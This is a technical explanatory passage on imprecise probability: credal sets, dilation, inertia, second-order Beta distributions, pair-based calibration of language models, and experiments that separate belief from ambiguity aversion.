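The two possible reports also lead to different sets with the same interval. If we then learn that the bent coin landed heads, every member of the set updated on "match" assigns probability 1 to heads on the fair coin, and every member of the set updated on "no match" assigns probability 1 to tails. This is a good answer to White, because the interval is only part of the belief. Eva and Stern add in *Comparative Opinion Loss* that rational people can become less opinionated as evidence comes in under a much broader range of theories, so dilation is not unique to credal sets.

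Dilation can still do harm. The statistician I. J. Good showed in 1967 that, roughly speaking, free information never lowers the expected value of a decision for someone with single probabilities. But someone with a set of probabilities might buy a ticket only if its expected profit is positive under every probability in the set. She would pay 40 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar if the fair coin landed heads. After the report she would refuse, giving up an expected profit of 10 cents. Philosophers have recovered only part of Good's result for credal sets.

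Dilation also shows that an interval's width doesn't measure the amount of evidence behind it. Conflicting evidence shows this too. If one reliable witness reports that a coin favours heads and another reports that it favours tails, a wide interval is reasonable even though there is more evidence than before. A tester who expects a model's ranges to narrow with every new fact would mark some good answers as mistakes. That expectation is safer when the new evidence is more of the same kind, such as further tosses of one coin.

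### When learning changes nothing

A credal set that starts from complete ignorance has the opposite problem, called inertia. Suppose a coin lands heads either 80% or 20% of the time, and the set contains every possible probability $\pi$ that it is the 80% coin. Five heads in a row are $4^5=1{,}024$ times as likely with the 80% coin, so each member updates to

$$\frac{1024\,\pi}{1024\,\pi+(1-\pi)}$$

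A member that started at 50% is now at 99.9%, but a member that started at one in a million is only at 0.1%. The interval is still 0% to 100%, and would be even after five thousand heads, because the set contains members with starting probabilities as low as one likes. Leaving out the members at exactly 0% and 100% would not narrow it either.

The statistician Peter Walley accepted this result. He thought a vacuous starting set was a trivial model of belief that nobody should expect to be useful, whereas evidence can narrow a nearly vacuous one. If the set starts at 1% to 99%, five heads move it to between 91% and almost 100%. The philosopher Susanna Rinard goes further, arguing that the vacuous set is never a legitimate state of belief. Others would change the updating rule to drop members of the set that gave the observed evidence a very small probability.

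These repairs work, but each needs a cut-off. With a starting set from one in a million to 999,999 in a million, the same five heads leave the lower probability at 0.1%, and it is hard to see what evidence about the coin could favour starting at 1%. *Evidentialism, Inertia, and Imprecise Probability* describes this kind of dilemma. People who think that beliefs should reflect only evidence seem to be stuck with inertia unless they let something besides evidence shape their beliefs. In *Imprecise Bayesianism and Global Belief Inertia*, Vallinder argues that the problem is quite general. Seamus Bradley still prefers some imprecise models to single probabilities, judging them on coherence, learning and insensitivity to how a problem is presented.

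Because of inertia, a language model that answers "0% to 100%" about a match between two unknown teams, then "40% to 80%" when given one result, has not updated a vacuous set member by member. The first range may have been a loose way of saying "I don't know", much as some survey respondents use 50%. Or the model may have produced the second range afresh, with no set behind either answer.

### Building a set for a language model

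Researchers usually assemble a credal set from several predictions. They can ask different models, reword the prompt, or run one model repeatedly, as in the pooling prompt of Yang and colleagues. With smaller neural networks, they often train several versions of the same network, called an ensemble, and use each version's predictions as one member of the set. *Efficient Credal Prediction through Decalibration* (2026) points out that retraining a large model even once is rarely feasible, so researchers have turned to substitutes that need less computation, such as adapters, small add-ons that they train while the original model stays fixed.

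*Credal Large Language Models* (Manchingal and colleagues, August 2026) uses five adapters per model. The adapters differ in which parts of the model they modify, their size, their learning rate, and their random sample of training data. Each adapter assigns a probability to every candidate answer, and the credal set consists of the five distributions and all their mixtures. The system gives a single answer only if that answer's lower probability exceeds the upper probability of every alternative. Otherwise it lists the answers that remain.

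In one of their examples, the probability interval depended heavily on whether it was calculated for the answer's opening word or its meaning. The question was what families make for the festival of Diwali, and the correct answer was "special holiday meals". The probability that the answer would begin with "special" ranged from 2.9% to 93.8% across the adapters, mainly because some gave more probability to the spelling with a capital S. The system then generated complete answers and used the adapters to judge which ones meant the same thing. All five adapters put the generated answers into one group, whose interval was 77.6% to 100%. The upper end is so high because it includes the probability of any answers the system didn't generate.

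On multiple-choice questions, the system committed to an answer 73–91% of the time, depending on the model and question set, and 89–98% of those answers were right. On questions about a passage, it committed to an answer 31–48% of the time, but only 4–8% of the time when the researchers replaced the passage with a wrong one.

The credal set itself adds less than these figures suggest. Manchingal and colleagues also averaged the same five adapters into a single distribution, and compared accuracy on the 80% of questions where each method was most confident. With Google's Gemma model on the passage questions, the credal method scored 85.0% and the average 84.5%, a difference of one question in 200. The largest gains, with two other models, were about 8 points. Those gains shrink by more than half when the averaging method ranks questions by how much the adapters disagree, which is also a single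 score, instead of by how spread out the average is. On one set of trivia questions, the average did better than the credal method with all three models. Most of the benefit seems to come from having several adapters. Keeping them as a set mainly provides a way to decide when to answer without tuning a confidence threshold.

The rule also uses only the intervals, so it would treat Ada and Ben alike. Red's lower probability of 30% is below Blue's upper probability of 40%, so the rule would keep Blue as a possible answer even though every member of Ada's set gives Red a higher probability than Blue.

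### One system's belief, or a record of variation

Isaac Levi, the philosopher who coined the term "credal set", argued that one person can be in conflict in the same way as a group. On this view, a person's belief is the whole set of opinions that she can't choose between. A set of five adapters or ten runs might represent a language model's belief in the same way.

If a probability range represents an AI system's beliefs, its bounds should guide the system's choices. With a lower probability of 60%, the system should be willing to pay 55 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if the event happens. New information should change each probability in the set, but asking the system again should not change the set. Ranges built from the lowest and highest answers fail this last test, because another answer can widen them but never narrow them. Suppose a model's answers vary evenly between 60% and 80%.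 Five runs would produce a range about 13 points wide on average, and twenty runs a range about 18 points wide, even though the model is the same. Manchingal and colleagues prove that adding adapters widens the bounds in the same way.

A model's repeated answers can also vary because it reports a precise belief unreliably, and the answers alone aren't enough to distinguish this from an imprecise belief. When the answers come from different companies' models, the set describes the group, and each model may hold a precise belief.

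The name "credal set" doesn't tell readers what a set represents either. Garces Arias, Rodemann and Heumann (2025), in *The Geometry of Creative Variability*, had four models write 100,000 stories and measured how much the stories for each prompt differed in meaning, vocabulary and grammar. Their "credal sets" consist of these diversity scores, so they don't give lower or upper probabilities for any event. The researchers classed the variation between sampling settings as epistemic uncertainty, which normally means uncertainty from lack of knowledge, although a user can change those settings without changing the model's knowledge. They put the epistemic share at 39.4% to 72.0%, depending on the model.

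For now, the sets that researchers build are easier to defend as records of variation than as complete measures of ignorance. Manchingal and colleagues make this distinction, describing disagreement among their five adapters as sensitivity to the chosen training runs. The adapters all share one underlying model, so they can agree and still repeat that model's error. Repeated runs of one model have the same weakness, as Claude's cancer-trial forecasts showed.

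Reporting how a model's answers vary can still show a user that an answer is unstable, provided the user is told what varied and how many answers were collected. For example, "five runs gave answers from 60% to 80%" is accurate whatever the model believes, but those runs alone don't support the claim that the event has a 60% to 80% chance of happening.

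## Probabilities about probabilities

A credal set doesn't rank the probabilities in it. Ada's set puts Red's chance of beating Blue anywhere from 30% to 50%, but it can't show that 40% seems more plausible to her than 31%. A second-order distribution can show this because it weights the candidate probabilities. In a Beta distribution, which has two parameters, $a$ and $b$, the mean is the best estimate of the event's probability, and a larger sum $a+b$ means a firmer estimate.

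The two numbers work like counts of successes and failures. Someone who starts with Beta(1, 1), which gives every probability from 0% to 100% the same weight, reaches Beta(3, 2) after two wins and one loss, and Beta(30, 20) after 29 wins and 19 losses. Both distributions have a mean of 0.6, so an ordinary forecast would be "60%" in either case. For a mean $m$, the variance is

$$\text{Var} = \frac{m(1-m)}{a+b+1}$$

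The variance is 0.24/6 = 0.04 for Beta(3, 2) and 0.24/51 ≈ 0.0047 for Beta(30, 20), so the standard deviations are 20 and about 7 percentage points. Beta(3, 2) has 90% of its weight between about 25% and 90%, and Beta(30, 20) between about 48% and 71%.

### The identification problem

Suppose a forecaster reports one of these distributions and the event then happens or doesn't. To work out how likely she thinks the event is, she averages over all the candidate probabilities, using her weights $f(p)$:

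$$P(\text{event}) = \int_0^1 p\, f(p)\, dp = m$$

The spread has dropped out. Now let a score pay $S(R,1)$ for the report $R$ if the event happens and $S(R,0)$ if it does not. She expects to receive

$$m\,S(R,1) + (1-m)\,S(R,0)$$

and her belief enters this only through $m$. A forecaster who believes Beta(3, 2) and one who believes Beta(30, 20) therefore expect the same payment for every report they could make. A score may well favour one of the two reports, but then it favours that report whichever of the two the forecaster believes. Dai, Teehan and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty*, a different team from the one behind ProbabilityBench, use the same pair of distributions to show this for the logarithmic score, a standard way of training forecasting models.

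Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2023), in *On Second-Order Scoring Rules for Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification*, studied the problem for machine learning, where many systems learn to output second-order distributions by minimizing a penalty on single outcomes. They conclude that no such penalty seems to be strictly proper. Averaging the Brier score over the reported distribution shows how a natural choice fails. For an outcome $y$ of 0 or 1, the average is

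$$(m-y)^2 + \text{Var}$$

so an honest report of Beta(3, 2) costs 0.04 more than a flat "60%". The system learns to claim certainty about the probability. Designers often counter this by adding a penalty for departing from the uniform distribution, which pushes the reports the other way. The spread then depends on how strong the designers made that penalty.

Scoring only the mean avoids both distortions. The Brier score of the mean is proper but not strictly proper, because all reports with the same mean score equally well. One theorem by Bengs and colleagues, as worded, would rule out even this score, which can't be right. They attribute the difficulty to the fact that the report is about probabilities but is scored only against an outcome, and nobody observes the probability in between.

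### Learning from pairs

Two outcomes help if they share the same underlying probability. Suppose Red will play Blue twice under identical conditions. If the chance of a Red win is $p$ in each match, Red wins both with probability $p^2$, and averaging over the forecaster's weights gives

$$P(\text{both}) = m^2 + \text{Var} = \frac{a}{a+b}\cdot\frac{a+1}{a+b+1}$$

This time the variance stays in. The chance of two wins is 0.365 under Beta(30, 20) and 0.4 under Beta(3, 2).

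| Belief about Red's chance | Red wins both | One win each | Blue wins both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly 60% | 36% | 48% | 16% |
| Beta(30, 20) | 36.5% | 47.1% | 16.5% |
| Beta(3, 2) | 40% | 40% | 20% |

The two results should agree more often when the estimate is less firm, because the first result is then a better clue to the second. The differences are small, so a tester needs many pairs. In 400 pairs, each from a different fixture with the same forecast, Beta(30, 20) implies about 188 split results and Beta(3, 2) implies 160. Chance would move either count by about 10, so 400 pairs would usually be enough to distinguish the two distributions, but 40 would be too few.

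*Experts Don't Cheat* (Johnson, Tarlow et al., 2024) turns this into a training method. It trains a model to predict two independent answers to the same question, letting it see one before it predicts the other. A model that already knows the right probabilities gains nothing from the first answer, so how far its prediction shifts measures what it doesn't know. With Beta(3, 2), seeing one win raises the chance of another from 60% to 66.7%, while with Beta(30, 20) the chance rises only to 60.8%. Multiplying the rise by the original probability gives the variance, which for Beta(3, 2) is 0.6 × 0.067 = 0.04.

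They prove that a model is calibrated on pairs if and only if its means and variances for single answers match those of the true probabilities across the cases it can't distinguish. They tested this by having networks predict what share of people would choose each label for small photographs, each of which more than 50 people had labelled. An ensemble of eight ordinary networks predicted that its squared error would be 0.014, but it was 0.053. When they made the task harder by scrambling the middle of each picture and adding categories, the ensemble still predicted 0.014, but its error rose to 0.148. The best network trained on pairs predicted errors of 0.054 and 0.153 on the two tasks, and its actual errors were 0.052 and 0.150. It was as accurate as the ensemble on the original labels.

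Johnson and colleagues also tried the method on text. They trained a small language model on true statements about the digits of π and used its shifts to filter out false statements. This worked at least as well as the usual filters, but the measure of confidence sometimes exceeded 1, which is impossible for a calibrated model. The general guarantee is also loose. For a calibrated estimate of 60% with a standard deviation of 7 points, it ensures only that the true probability lies within 31 points of the estimate in 95% of such cases.

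Two outcomes per case give the distribution's mean and variance, which determine $a$ and $b$ if the distribution is a Beta. They cannot distinguish it from other shapes with the same mean and variance. *Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* (Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues, 2024) extends the idea to any number of outcomes per case. A third outcome adds information about how lopsided the distribution is, and more outcomes gradually reveal its whole shape.

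Their example is a model that gives an X-ray a 50% chance of showing a bone that needs a cast. Perhaps all the X-rays it rates at 50% are borderline, and doctors would split evenly on each. Or perhaps half clearly show a bone that needs a cast and half clearly don't, and the model can't distinguish them. If one doctor judges each X-ray, half the verdicts will be yes in either case. If two doctors judge each one, they will disagree on half of the X-rays in the first case and none in the second.

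The method requires cases that someone can judge twice. Doctors can give second opinions, but as Ahdritz and colleagues note, a patient's health outcome happens only once. An election or a cup match also happens only once. A forecaster could pair the match with another that seems similar, but any real difference between them would distort the estimate of her uncertainty.

In *The Minimax Rate of Perturbed Second-Order Calibration*, Ciosek, Rafiee and colleagues (2026) show roughly how many pairs testers need when pairs are available. They measure how far a system's stated means and variances are from those the pairs imply. Quadrupling the number of pairs roughly halves the error in this measurement, and they prove that no method can do much better. They can also correct a system by replacing its stated mean and variance with the values the pairs imply for similar reports. Their guarantee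 holds only if they add a little random noise to the system's outputs, because without some such smoothing even unlimited data may not be enough.

### Human forecasts as the extra signal

Since each forecasting question resolves only once, Dai and colleagues used disagreement among human forecasters as information about the spread. They collected 11,355 resolved yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, where people submit probabilities, and Polymarket, where they bet. A language model gives a probability for each question. A second, much smaller model, the Beta-Bernoulli calibrator, takes the question and that probability as input and produces a weighted mixture of five Beta distributions. The mixture's mean is the corrected forecast, and its variance is meant to show how uncertain that forecast is.

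The calibrator learns the mean of its distribution from outcomes and the shape from human forecasts. A simulation with 30,000 questions shows why it needs both. For questions whose true distribution was Beta(50, 10), a network trained on outcomes alone produced Beta(1.4, 0.4). Its mean was roughly right (0.78 instead of 0.83), but the distribution was far too wide. Adding simulated human forecasts to the training changed the result to Beta(44.8, 9.1). But the researchers drew those forecasts from the true distribution, so they assumed that human disagreement has the right shape.

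On 1,614 later questions, the calibrator improved the forecasts of all seven language models they tried. These are the Brier scores for some of them, where lower is better:

| Model that states the forecast | Stated forecast | Calibrator, outcomes only | Calibrator, outcomes and human forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.146 | 0.128 | 0.125 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.157 | 0.138 | 0.135 |
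| Qwen3-32B | 0.158 | 0.135 | 0.133 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.185 | 0.138 | 0.137 |

Most of the gain came from the outcomes. The human forecasts improved the scores by a further 0.001 to 0.003, which is about the size of the variation between training runs, though the scores improved every time. Because 83% of the test questions resolved to "no", answering 17% every time would have scored 0.141, better than any of these models' own forecasts. The average human forecast scored 0.061.

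Dai and colleagues then tested which measure of uncertainty best predicts large errors. They ranked the questions by each measure and plotted the average Brier score along the ranking. For language models' stated confidence in their own forecasts, the curve was noisy, and lower confidence did not generally go with larger errors. The variance across repeated answers predicted errors better, but it distinguished poorly among the most uncertain questions. Errors rose steadily with the calibrator's variance, whichever model made the forecast. Dai and colleagues smoothed the curves over 300 questions at a time and gave no summary figure for the size of the calibrator's advantage.

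It also omits an obvious alternative predictor of error, the calibrator's own mean. A calibrated forecast of $m$ has an expected Brier score of $m(1-m)$, which is 0.25 at 50% and 0.0475 at 5%, so forecasts near 50% have larger expected errors however firm they are. The variance of a Beta distribution with mean $m$ contains the same factor, so the spread could predict errors for that reason alone.

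*Can we trust our models?* (Hoarau, 2026) supports this suspicion with a theorem about systems whose means are right for every distribution they report. With such a system, the event happens 60% of the time after a report of Beta(3, 2) and also 60% of the time after Beta(30, 20). Once the mean is known, the spread adds no information about the outcome. If the calibrator's spread did predict errors among forecasts with the same mean, that would be a sign that some of those means still needed correcting. Hoarau calls systems that meet the condition "epistemically calibrated", but the term overstates what the condition guarantees, because a forecaster with good means who chose her spreads at random would also meet it.

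The calibrator's spread is best understood as its prediction of how much human forecasts would vary. For Metaculus, that means variation between people, but for Polymarket, which supplied about three quarters of the test questions, Dai and colleagues used how the market price had moved over time. They acknowledge that the spread doesn't represent the uncertainty of the language model that made the forecast, since the calibrator has no access to that model's internal confidence. The calibrator receives only the question and a number, so if a well-informed model and an ignorant one both answer 60%, it gives both the same distribution.

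Disagreement among people can also be a misleading measure of their ignorance. If a hundred people who have never heard of Red or Blue all say 50%, their forecasts form a single spike, and the calibrator would learn to report a firm 50%. It would learn to report a wide spread from a hundred well-informed people who weigh the same evidence differently. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) uses a Beta distribution for a different quantity, how confident an answer sounds, so a large $a+b$ there means that readers agree about the answer's tone.

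### Putting a spread into words

A user is unlikely to want "Beta(30, 20)" as an answer, so a system that has such a distribution must describe it in words. In *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (July 2026), Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil tested whether nine language models can do this. Each model received 100 probabilities drawn from a Beta distribution and was told they were predictions of an event such as a flood or a cancer diagnosis. It then chose one of seven phrases for how likely the event was, from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain", and one of seven for how uncertain the prediction was, from "completely certain" to "completely uncertain". The researchers supplied the distributions, so the test measures how well the models put a given distribution into words and doesn't cover the models' own beliefs.

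The score, from 0 to 1, measures whether stronger phrases went with higher values, with a deduction for phrases a model never used. GPT-5.4 scored 0.96 for likelihood but 0.37 for uncertainty, where no model scored above 0.40. The models mostly used "somewhat certain" and "somewhat uncertain". Telling them the distribution's peak and its $a+b$ directly didn't help, which suggests they had trouble choosing words and not just working out the statistics.

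The scoring makes the result look somewhat worse than it is. It ranks distributions by $a+b$, although people more naturally judge uncertainty by the spread, which also depends on the mean. When Cerda-Mardini and colleagues scored by variance instead, GPT-5.4's score rose to 0.57. Their distributions were also all fairly firm, with $a+b$ between 50 and 950. Beta(30, 20) would be among the vaguest, and none was nearly as vague as Beta(3, 2). A model that never gave the answer "completely uncertain" was therefore arguably right, but lost points for it. A test that included much vaguer distributions would be fairer.

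Translating verbal descriptions of belief into distributions is also difficult. In *LLM-Prior* (2025), a language model did this using Beta distributions. It gave Beta(1, 1) for no information, which is the standard choice. For a person "quite confident" that a coin was fair, it gave Beta(5, 5). With that prior, eight heads in ten tosses would raise the person's estimated probability of heads from 50% to 65%, which most people who trusted a coin would find too large a change.

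Models can also write down a distribution without going through words. *OpenEstimate* (2025) has them choose a Beta, normal or log-normal distribution for statistics drawn from large datasets, such as one on private companies. An ordinary proper scoring rule works for quantities like these because the true values can be looked up, as with the share of start-ups that reach a second round of funding. The identification problem arises only when the unknown number is itself the chance of a single event.

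### The regress and the collapse

The statistician Leonard Savage raised two objections to second-order probabilities in 1954. One is that they lead to an endless regress. A forecaster who is too unsure of Red's chances to name a single probability can hardly name exact weights for all the candidate probabilities. She would need probabilities for the weights, then probabilities for those, and so on.

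Part of the answer is that she can average each further level into the one below it. Suppose she can't decide between Beta(30, 20) and Beta(3, 2) and gives each a 50% chance. Their mixture is another second-order distribution, which gives Red a 60% chance of winning one match and a 38.2% chance of winning two. For any series of matches between these teams, the mixture gives the same predictions as the three-level belief. She needs only the levels that her evidence can inform, and a third would matter only if she also had results from other pairs of teams, which could show which of the two distributions better describes the league.

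The regress is therefore harmless in practice, but her weights could still be wrong. Someone unsure whether $a$ should be 3 or 4 has a real doubt, and averaging over the two only produces another exact distribution. A similar problem arises with probability intervals, since a person who can't choose between 55% and 60% may find it no easier to say whether her interval starts at 30% or 32%.

Savage's other objection is that a distribution over probabilities reduces to a single probability, its mean. A ticket that pays a dollar if Red wins tonight is worth 60 cents under both Beta(3, 2) and Beta(30, 20), so someone who maximizes expected value will treat the two beliefs alike. This reasoning is behind the German business survey's use of a range as a sign that a manager was not thinking in terms of a single probability. The identification problem arises for the same reason, because a score on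 one outcome is a kind of bet on it.

The objection is correct for a single bet that the forecaster must accept or refuse now, if she cares only about expected value. It fails when two outcomes depend on the same unknown probability. A ticket that pays a dollar if Red wins both matches is worth 36.5 cents under Beta(30, 20) and 40 cents under Beta(3, 2), though both distributions have a mean of 0.6. The objection also fails if she can gather evidence before she decides, since evidence helps her more when her belief is vaguer. Gärdenfors and Sahlin would reject the premise that only expected value matters, and let the reliability of a probability affect even a single choice.

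### What the weights add, and what they cost

Averaging a second-order distribution gives its holder a best estimate, and so a fair price for a bet. However little she knows, she would buy the bet just below that price and sell it just above. A credal set has no weights to average with, so its holder can decline both sides of the bet. Second-order distributions are therefore easier to act on, but they are a poor way to express suspended judgement.

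Weights also let evidence change the estimate. The set that contained every possible starting probability stayed at 0% to 100% after five thousand heads. Beta(1, 1) also allows every probability, but after eight heads in ten tosses it becomes Beta(9, 3), with a mean of 75%.

By choosing weights, the forecaster also commits to claims she may have no grounds for. Beta(1, 1), which looks neutral between Red and Blue, implies that Red has exactly a 50% chance of winning one match and exactly a one-in-three chance of winning two. Beta(0.5, 0.5) looks equally neutral but puts the chance of two wins at 37.5%. Someone who has never heard of either team has no reason to prefer one of these numbers. She could use a credal set that includes both distributions, but it would give her a range for the second match, whereas a single Beta gives her a number.

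## Separating belief from dislike of unknown odds

Economists often infer beliefs from bets, because someone who can win or lose money has a reason to choose carefully. But how much a forecaster will bet on Red depends both on how likely she thinks Red is to win and on how she feels about betting without knowing the odds. A forecaster with a fairly firm belief and a strong dislike of unknown odds may bet exactly like one with a vaguer belief and a milder dislike.

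### Ellsberg's two urns

Daniel Ellsberg described the standard example in 1961. In the version that *Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026) quotes, one urn contains 100 red and black balls in unknown proportions, and another contains 50 red and 50 black. You choose an urn and a colour, and win $100 if you draw that colour. Many people don't care which colour they bet on but prefer the urn with known odds.

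No single probability explains this. Someone who prefers the known urn when betting on red would have to think that red has less than a 50% chance in the other urn. If she also prefers it when betting on black, she would have to think the same of black, but the two chances must add up to 100%. A probability interval can explain her choices, because if the chance of red could be anything from 0% to 100%, so could the chance of black, and a cautious person will value both bets less. How much less depends on her ambiguity attitude, and another person with the same interval might not value them less at all.

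The pattern isn't universal. *Ever since Ellsberg* (Dembo, Kariv and colleagues, 2026) found that people's choices were as consistent with expected utility when the odds were unknown as when they were known, although people differed considerably. A researcher inferring beliefs from bets therefore can't assume a typical attitude to unknown odds and subtract it.

### What a matching probability mixes together

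The usual way to infer a person's belief from bets is to find their matching probability, the known chance of winning that makes a bet as attractive to them as a bet on the event. The researcher offers a choice between a bet that pays a prize if the event happens and one that pays the same prize if a red ball is drawn from an urn with known contents. The researcher then varies the share of red balls until the person has no preference between the bets. Because the prize is the same, how much the person values money doesn't affect the result. If the person has a single probability for the event and maximizes expected utility, the matching probability equals that probability.

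For someone with a probability interval, a common model makes the matching probability a weighted average of the two ends:

$$m(E)=\alpha\,\underline{p}(E)+(1-\alpha)\,\overline{p}(E)$$

The weight $\alpha$ represents her attitude to ambiguity. When $\alpha$ is 1, she considers only the lower probability, as under maximin. When it is one half, she bets according to the midpoint, and when it is higher, she dislikes ambiguity in Ellsberg's sense. Even then, she may prefer ambiguity when the known odds are poor. For example, suppose an urn contains ten colours in unknown proportions. If $\alpha$ is 0.8 and her interval for one colour is 0% to 100%, she values a bet on that colour as if it had a 20% chance of winning, so she prefers it to a bet with a known 10% chance.

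Suppose Cleo's interval for a Red win is 30% to 60% and her weight is 0.7, while Dan's interval is 35% to 55% and his weight is 0.8. Cleo's interval for Red not winning is then 40% to 70%, and Dan's is 45% to 65%.

| | Bet on Red | Bet against Red |
|---|---|---|
| Cleo | 0.7 × 30% + 0.3 × 60% = 39% | 0.7 × 40% + 0.3 × 70% = 49% |
| Dan | 0.8 × 35% + 0.2 × 55% = 39% | 0.8 × 45% + 0.2 × 65% = 49% |

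The researcher has two equations and three unknowns (the two ends of the interval and the weight), so these bets can't distinguish Cleo from Dan. Rearranging the equations shows what is missing:

$$\underline{p}+\overline{p}=1+m(E)-m(\text{not }E)$$

$$(2\alpha-1)(\overline{p}-\underline{p})=1-m(E)-m(\text{not }E)$$

The first equation gives the midpoint of the interval, which is 45% for both. The second gives only the product of attitude and width, here 12 percentage points. The interval could be 12 points wide, if the person considers only the worst case, or as much as 90, if her weight is about 0.57. The bets therefore don't determine the width, which is what a range adds to a point probability. Yang and colleagues' betting prompt would hide even the 12-point shortfall, since it makes the model's prices sum to exactly $1.

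### Urns whose odds are a range

Abdellaoui, Colo and Hill (2026), in *Eliciting Multiple Prior Beliefs*, solve the problem by comparing the event with urns whose odds are only partly known. They might tell a participant that an urn of 100 balls has at least 30 red and at least 40 blue, but not the colors of the other 30. The chance of drawing red is then between 30% and 60%, and the chance of blue between 40% and 70%.

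The method is to look for an urn where a person considers a bet on red as good as a bet on the event, and a bet on blue as good as a bet against the event. The range of probabilities for red in that urn is that person's matching probability interval.

Offering Cleo and Dan the same 100-ball urn can separate them. Suppose it has at least 35 red and at least 45 blue balls, so red has a 35% to 55% chance. Dan's interval for Red is the same, so he is indifferent between the urn and the match in both tests. With Cleo's weight of 0.7, the urn bets are worth 41% to her on red and 51% on blue, while her bets on the match are worth 39% and 49%. She therefore prefers the urn each time, which shows that its odds are less vague than her belief about the match. She is indifferent only when the researcher widens the urn's range to 30% to 60%.

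This works for any weight except one half. Let $x$ be the difference between the lower end of the urn's range and the lower end of hers, and $y$ the same difference for the upper ends. Her two indifferences require

$$\alpha x+(1-\alpha)y=0\qquad\text{and}\qquad(1-\alpha)x+\alpha y=0$$

Adding the equations gives $x+y=0$, and subtracting one from the other gives $(2\alpha-1)(x-y)=0$. Unless $\alpha$ is one half, $x$ and $y$ must both be zero, so the urn's range is the same as hers. The researcher doesn't need to know $\alpha$. If $\alpha$ is exactly one half, she cares only about midpoints, so many urns would match her belief equally well.

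The method assumes that people have the same attitude to the urn as to the event. Abdellaoui and colleagues defend this by comparing ambiguity attitude to the value someone puts on money, which economists also treat as the same from one bet to the next. But a person might distrust a stranger's partly described urn and still enjoy betting on her own city's weather. Suppose Cleo's weight is 0.7 for football and 0.8 for urns. The urn that matches her bets then has a range of 35% to 55%, so the method would report Dan's interval as hers and again fail to separate her belief from her dislike of unknown odds.

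The method's other assumptions are weaker. It doesn't require people to have a precise underlying probability or to treat probabilities linearly. It still works in most realistic cases if people overweight small chances, and also if they choose by minimax regret.

### Bags, temperatures and exam marks

No continuous score can strictly reward a truthful interval, so Abdellaoui and colleagues paid participants according to their choices. In up to 12 rounds, participants chose between bets on an event and bets on urns, and a program used each answer to select the next urn. Participants then checked the resulting range on a slider with two cursors, which showed the choices the range implied. At the end, the computer picked one choice at random, and the participant played that bet for a chance to win €20 on top of a fixed €10. Participants who had chosen an urn counted out the promised red and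 blue balls themselves, and the remaining balls came from an urn of unknown composition.

The first experiment used bags of 100 green and yellow chips. The 101 participants knew only the results of 4, 20 or 100 earlier draws, of which a quarter or half had been green. Each person gave ranges through choices for three bags and stated them directly for the other three. The table shows the median width of these ranges in percentage points.

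| Earlier draws | Share green | Inferred from choices | Stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 25% | 48 | 50 |
| 20 | 25% | 33 | 50 |
| 100 | 25% | 10 | 27 |
| 4 | 50% | 64 | 50 |
| 20 | 50% | 48 | 50 |
| 100 | 50% | 10 | 50 |

The ranges inferred from choices narrowed as the evidence grew. They were wider after 4 draws than after 100 for 49 of the 51 people who saw half green and 45 of the 50 who saw a quarter green. The size of the change is also sensible. Someone who starts with a Beta(1, 1) prior and sees half green would put 95% probability on a range about 71 points wide after 4 draws and 19 points wide after 100. The inferred range contained the mean of such a distribution in 80% of cases.

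Abdellaoui and colleagues conclude that stated ranges approximate the inferred ones fairly well in aggregate, though they may overstate imprecision when people have plenty of information. This seems generous. The two methods agree reasonably well after 4 draws, but for the bags that were half green, the median stated range was 50 percentage points wide no matter how many draws people had seen. Many people may have picked a familiar range, such as 25% to 75%, without considering how much they had learned from the sample. The two methods also don't agree closely on who has the vaguer beliefs, since the correlation between a person's average widths under them was only 0.23.

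The other two experiments used real events and only the choice-based method for ranges. In one, 80 students in Paris bet on whether the minimum temperature on a past winter day had been below certain values. The median student's average range was 23 points wide for Paris temperatures and 28 for Sydney temperatures, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. In the other, 52 business students bet on candidates' marks in entrance exams they had taken themselves. The median was 9 points for mathematics and 14 for a text summary, which candidates consider less predictable. This difference was significant.

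Across the three experiments, 230 of the 233 participants had an average width above zero. Abdellaoui and colleagues treat this as support for the dementia survey's finding that imprecise beliefs are common. It is weaker support than it seems, because a width can't be negative, so one careless choice is enough to push a participant's average above zero. The changes in width as the evidence changed are better support for the method.

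The students who bet on Paris temperatures also gave ordinary matching probabilities, from which Abdellaoui and colleagues calculated the weight. The median was 0.80, which indicates a clear dislike of ambiguity. In an appendix to an earlier version of the paper, Abdellaoui, Colo and Hill (2024) report that fewer than a quarter of these students had a weight of one half or less. They also checked whether participants were gaming the payments. A participant who realized that her reported range determined which choices the computer could draw would do best to answer 0%, 100% or "0% to 100%". Only one person gave such answers for more than half of the events.

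### Measuring attitudes in population surveys

A session with this method takes about an hour, which is too long for most surveys. Dimmock, Kouwenberg and Wakker (2016) used matching probabilities to measure ambiguity attitudes in a large representative sample. Baillon and colleagues (2018) developed two indices that work for natural events such as stock prices. The first is the shortfall from the example of Cleo and Dan, averaged over several events. The second measures how little a person's bets respond to differences in likelihood.

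To calculate the indices for a league match between Red and Blue, the researcher finds matching probabilities for a Red win, a draw and a Blue win, and for each pair of results, such as "Red win or draw". Suppose the matching probabilities average 30% for single results and 55% for pairs. The first index is 100% − 30% − 55% = 15%. With precise probabilities and no ambiguity attitude, the averages would be 33.3% and 66.7%, a gap of 33.3 points. The actual gap is 25 points, which is a quarter less, so the second index is 25%.

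If the person's interval is equally wide for every event, the second index is that width, and the weight follows:

$$\alpha=\tfrac12\left(\frac{15\%}{25\%}+1\right)=0.8$$

Abdellaoui and colleagues object that this condition often fails. In their exam experiment, widths differed significantly between events, and students were surest about the lowest marks. They found no such difference for the temperatures, and the formula gave a weight of 0.82, close to their own 0.80. But they used their own interval widths as the second index, so the agreement doesn't independently test the survey measure. The first index doesn't depend on the condition, so it still summarizes well how much people mark down bets with unknown odds, even where the width is in doubt.

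Ambiguity attitudes may also affect answers to surveys that involve no bets. Vinogradov, Lamla and Makhlouf (2024), in *Survey-based expectations and uncertainty attitudes*, analysed about 18,000 American responses on inflation. People who disliked ambiguity reported expectations about 2 percentage points lower than others did, although economists usually associate pessimism with higher expected inflation. Vinogradov and colleagues think that respondents try to avoid a large error by moving very high or very low estimates toward the middle, and that a dislike of ambiguity strengthens this tendency. Consistent with this explanation, ambiguity-averse people were most common among those who gave middling answers. Two thirds of respondents also said that inflation would probably turn out higher than the figure they had given.

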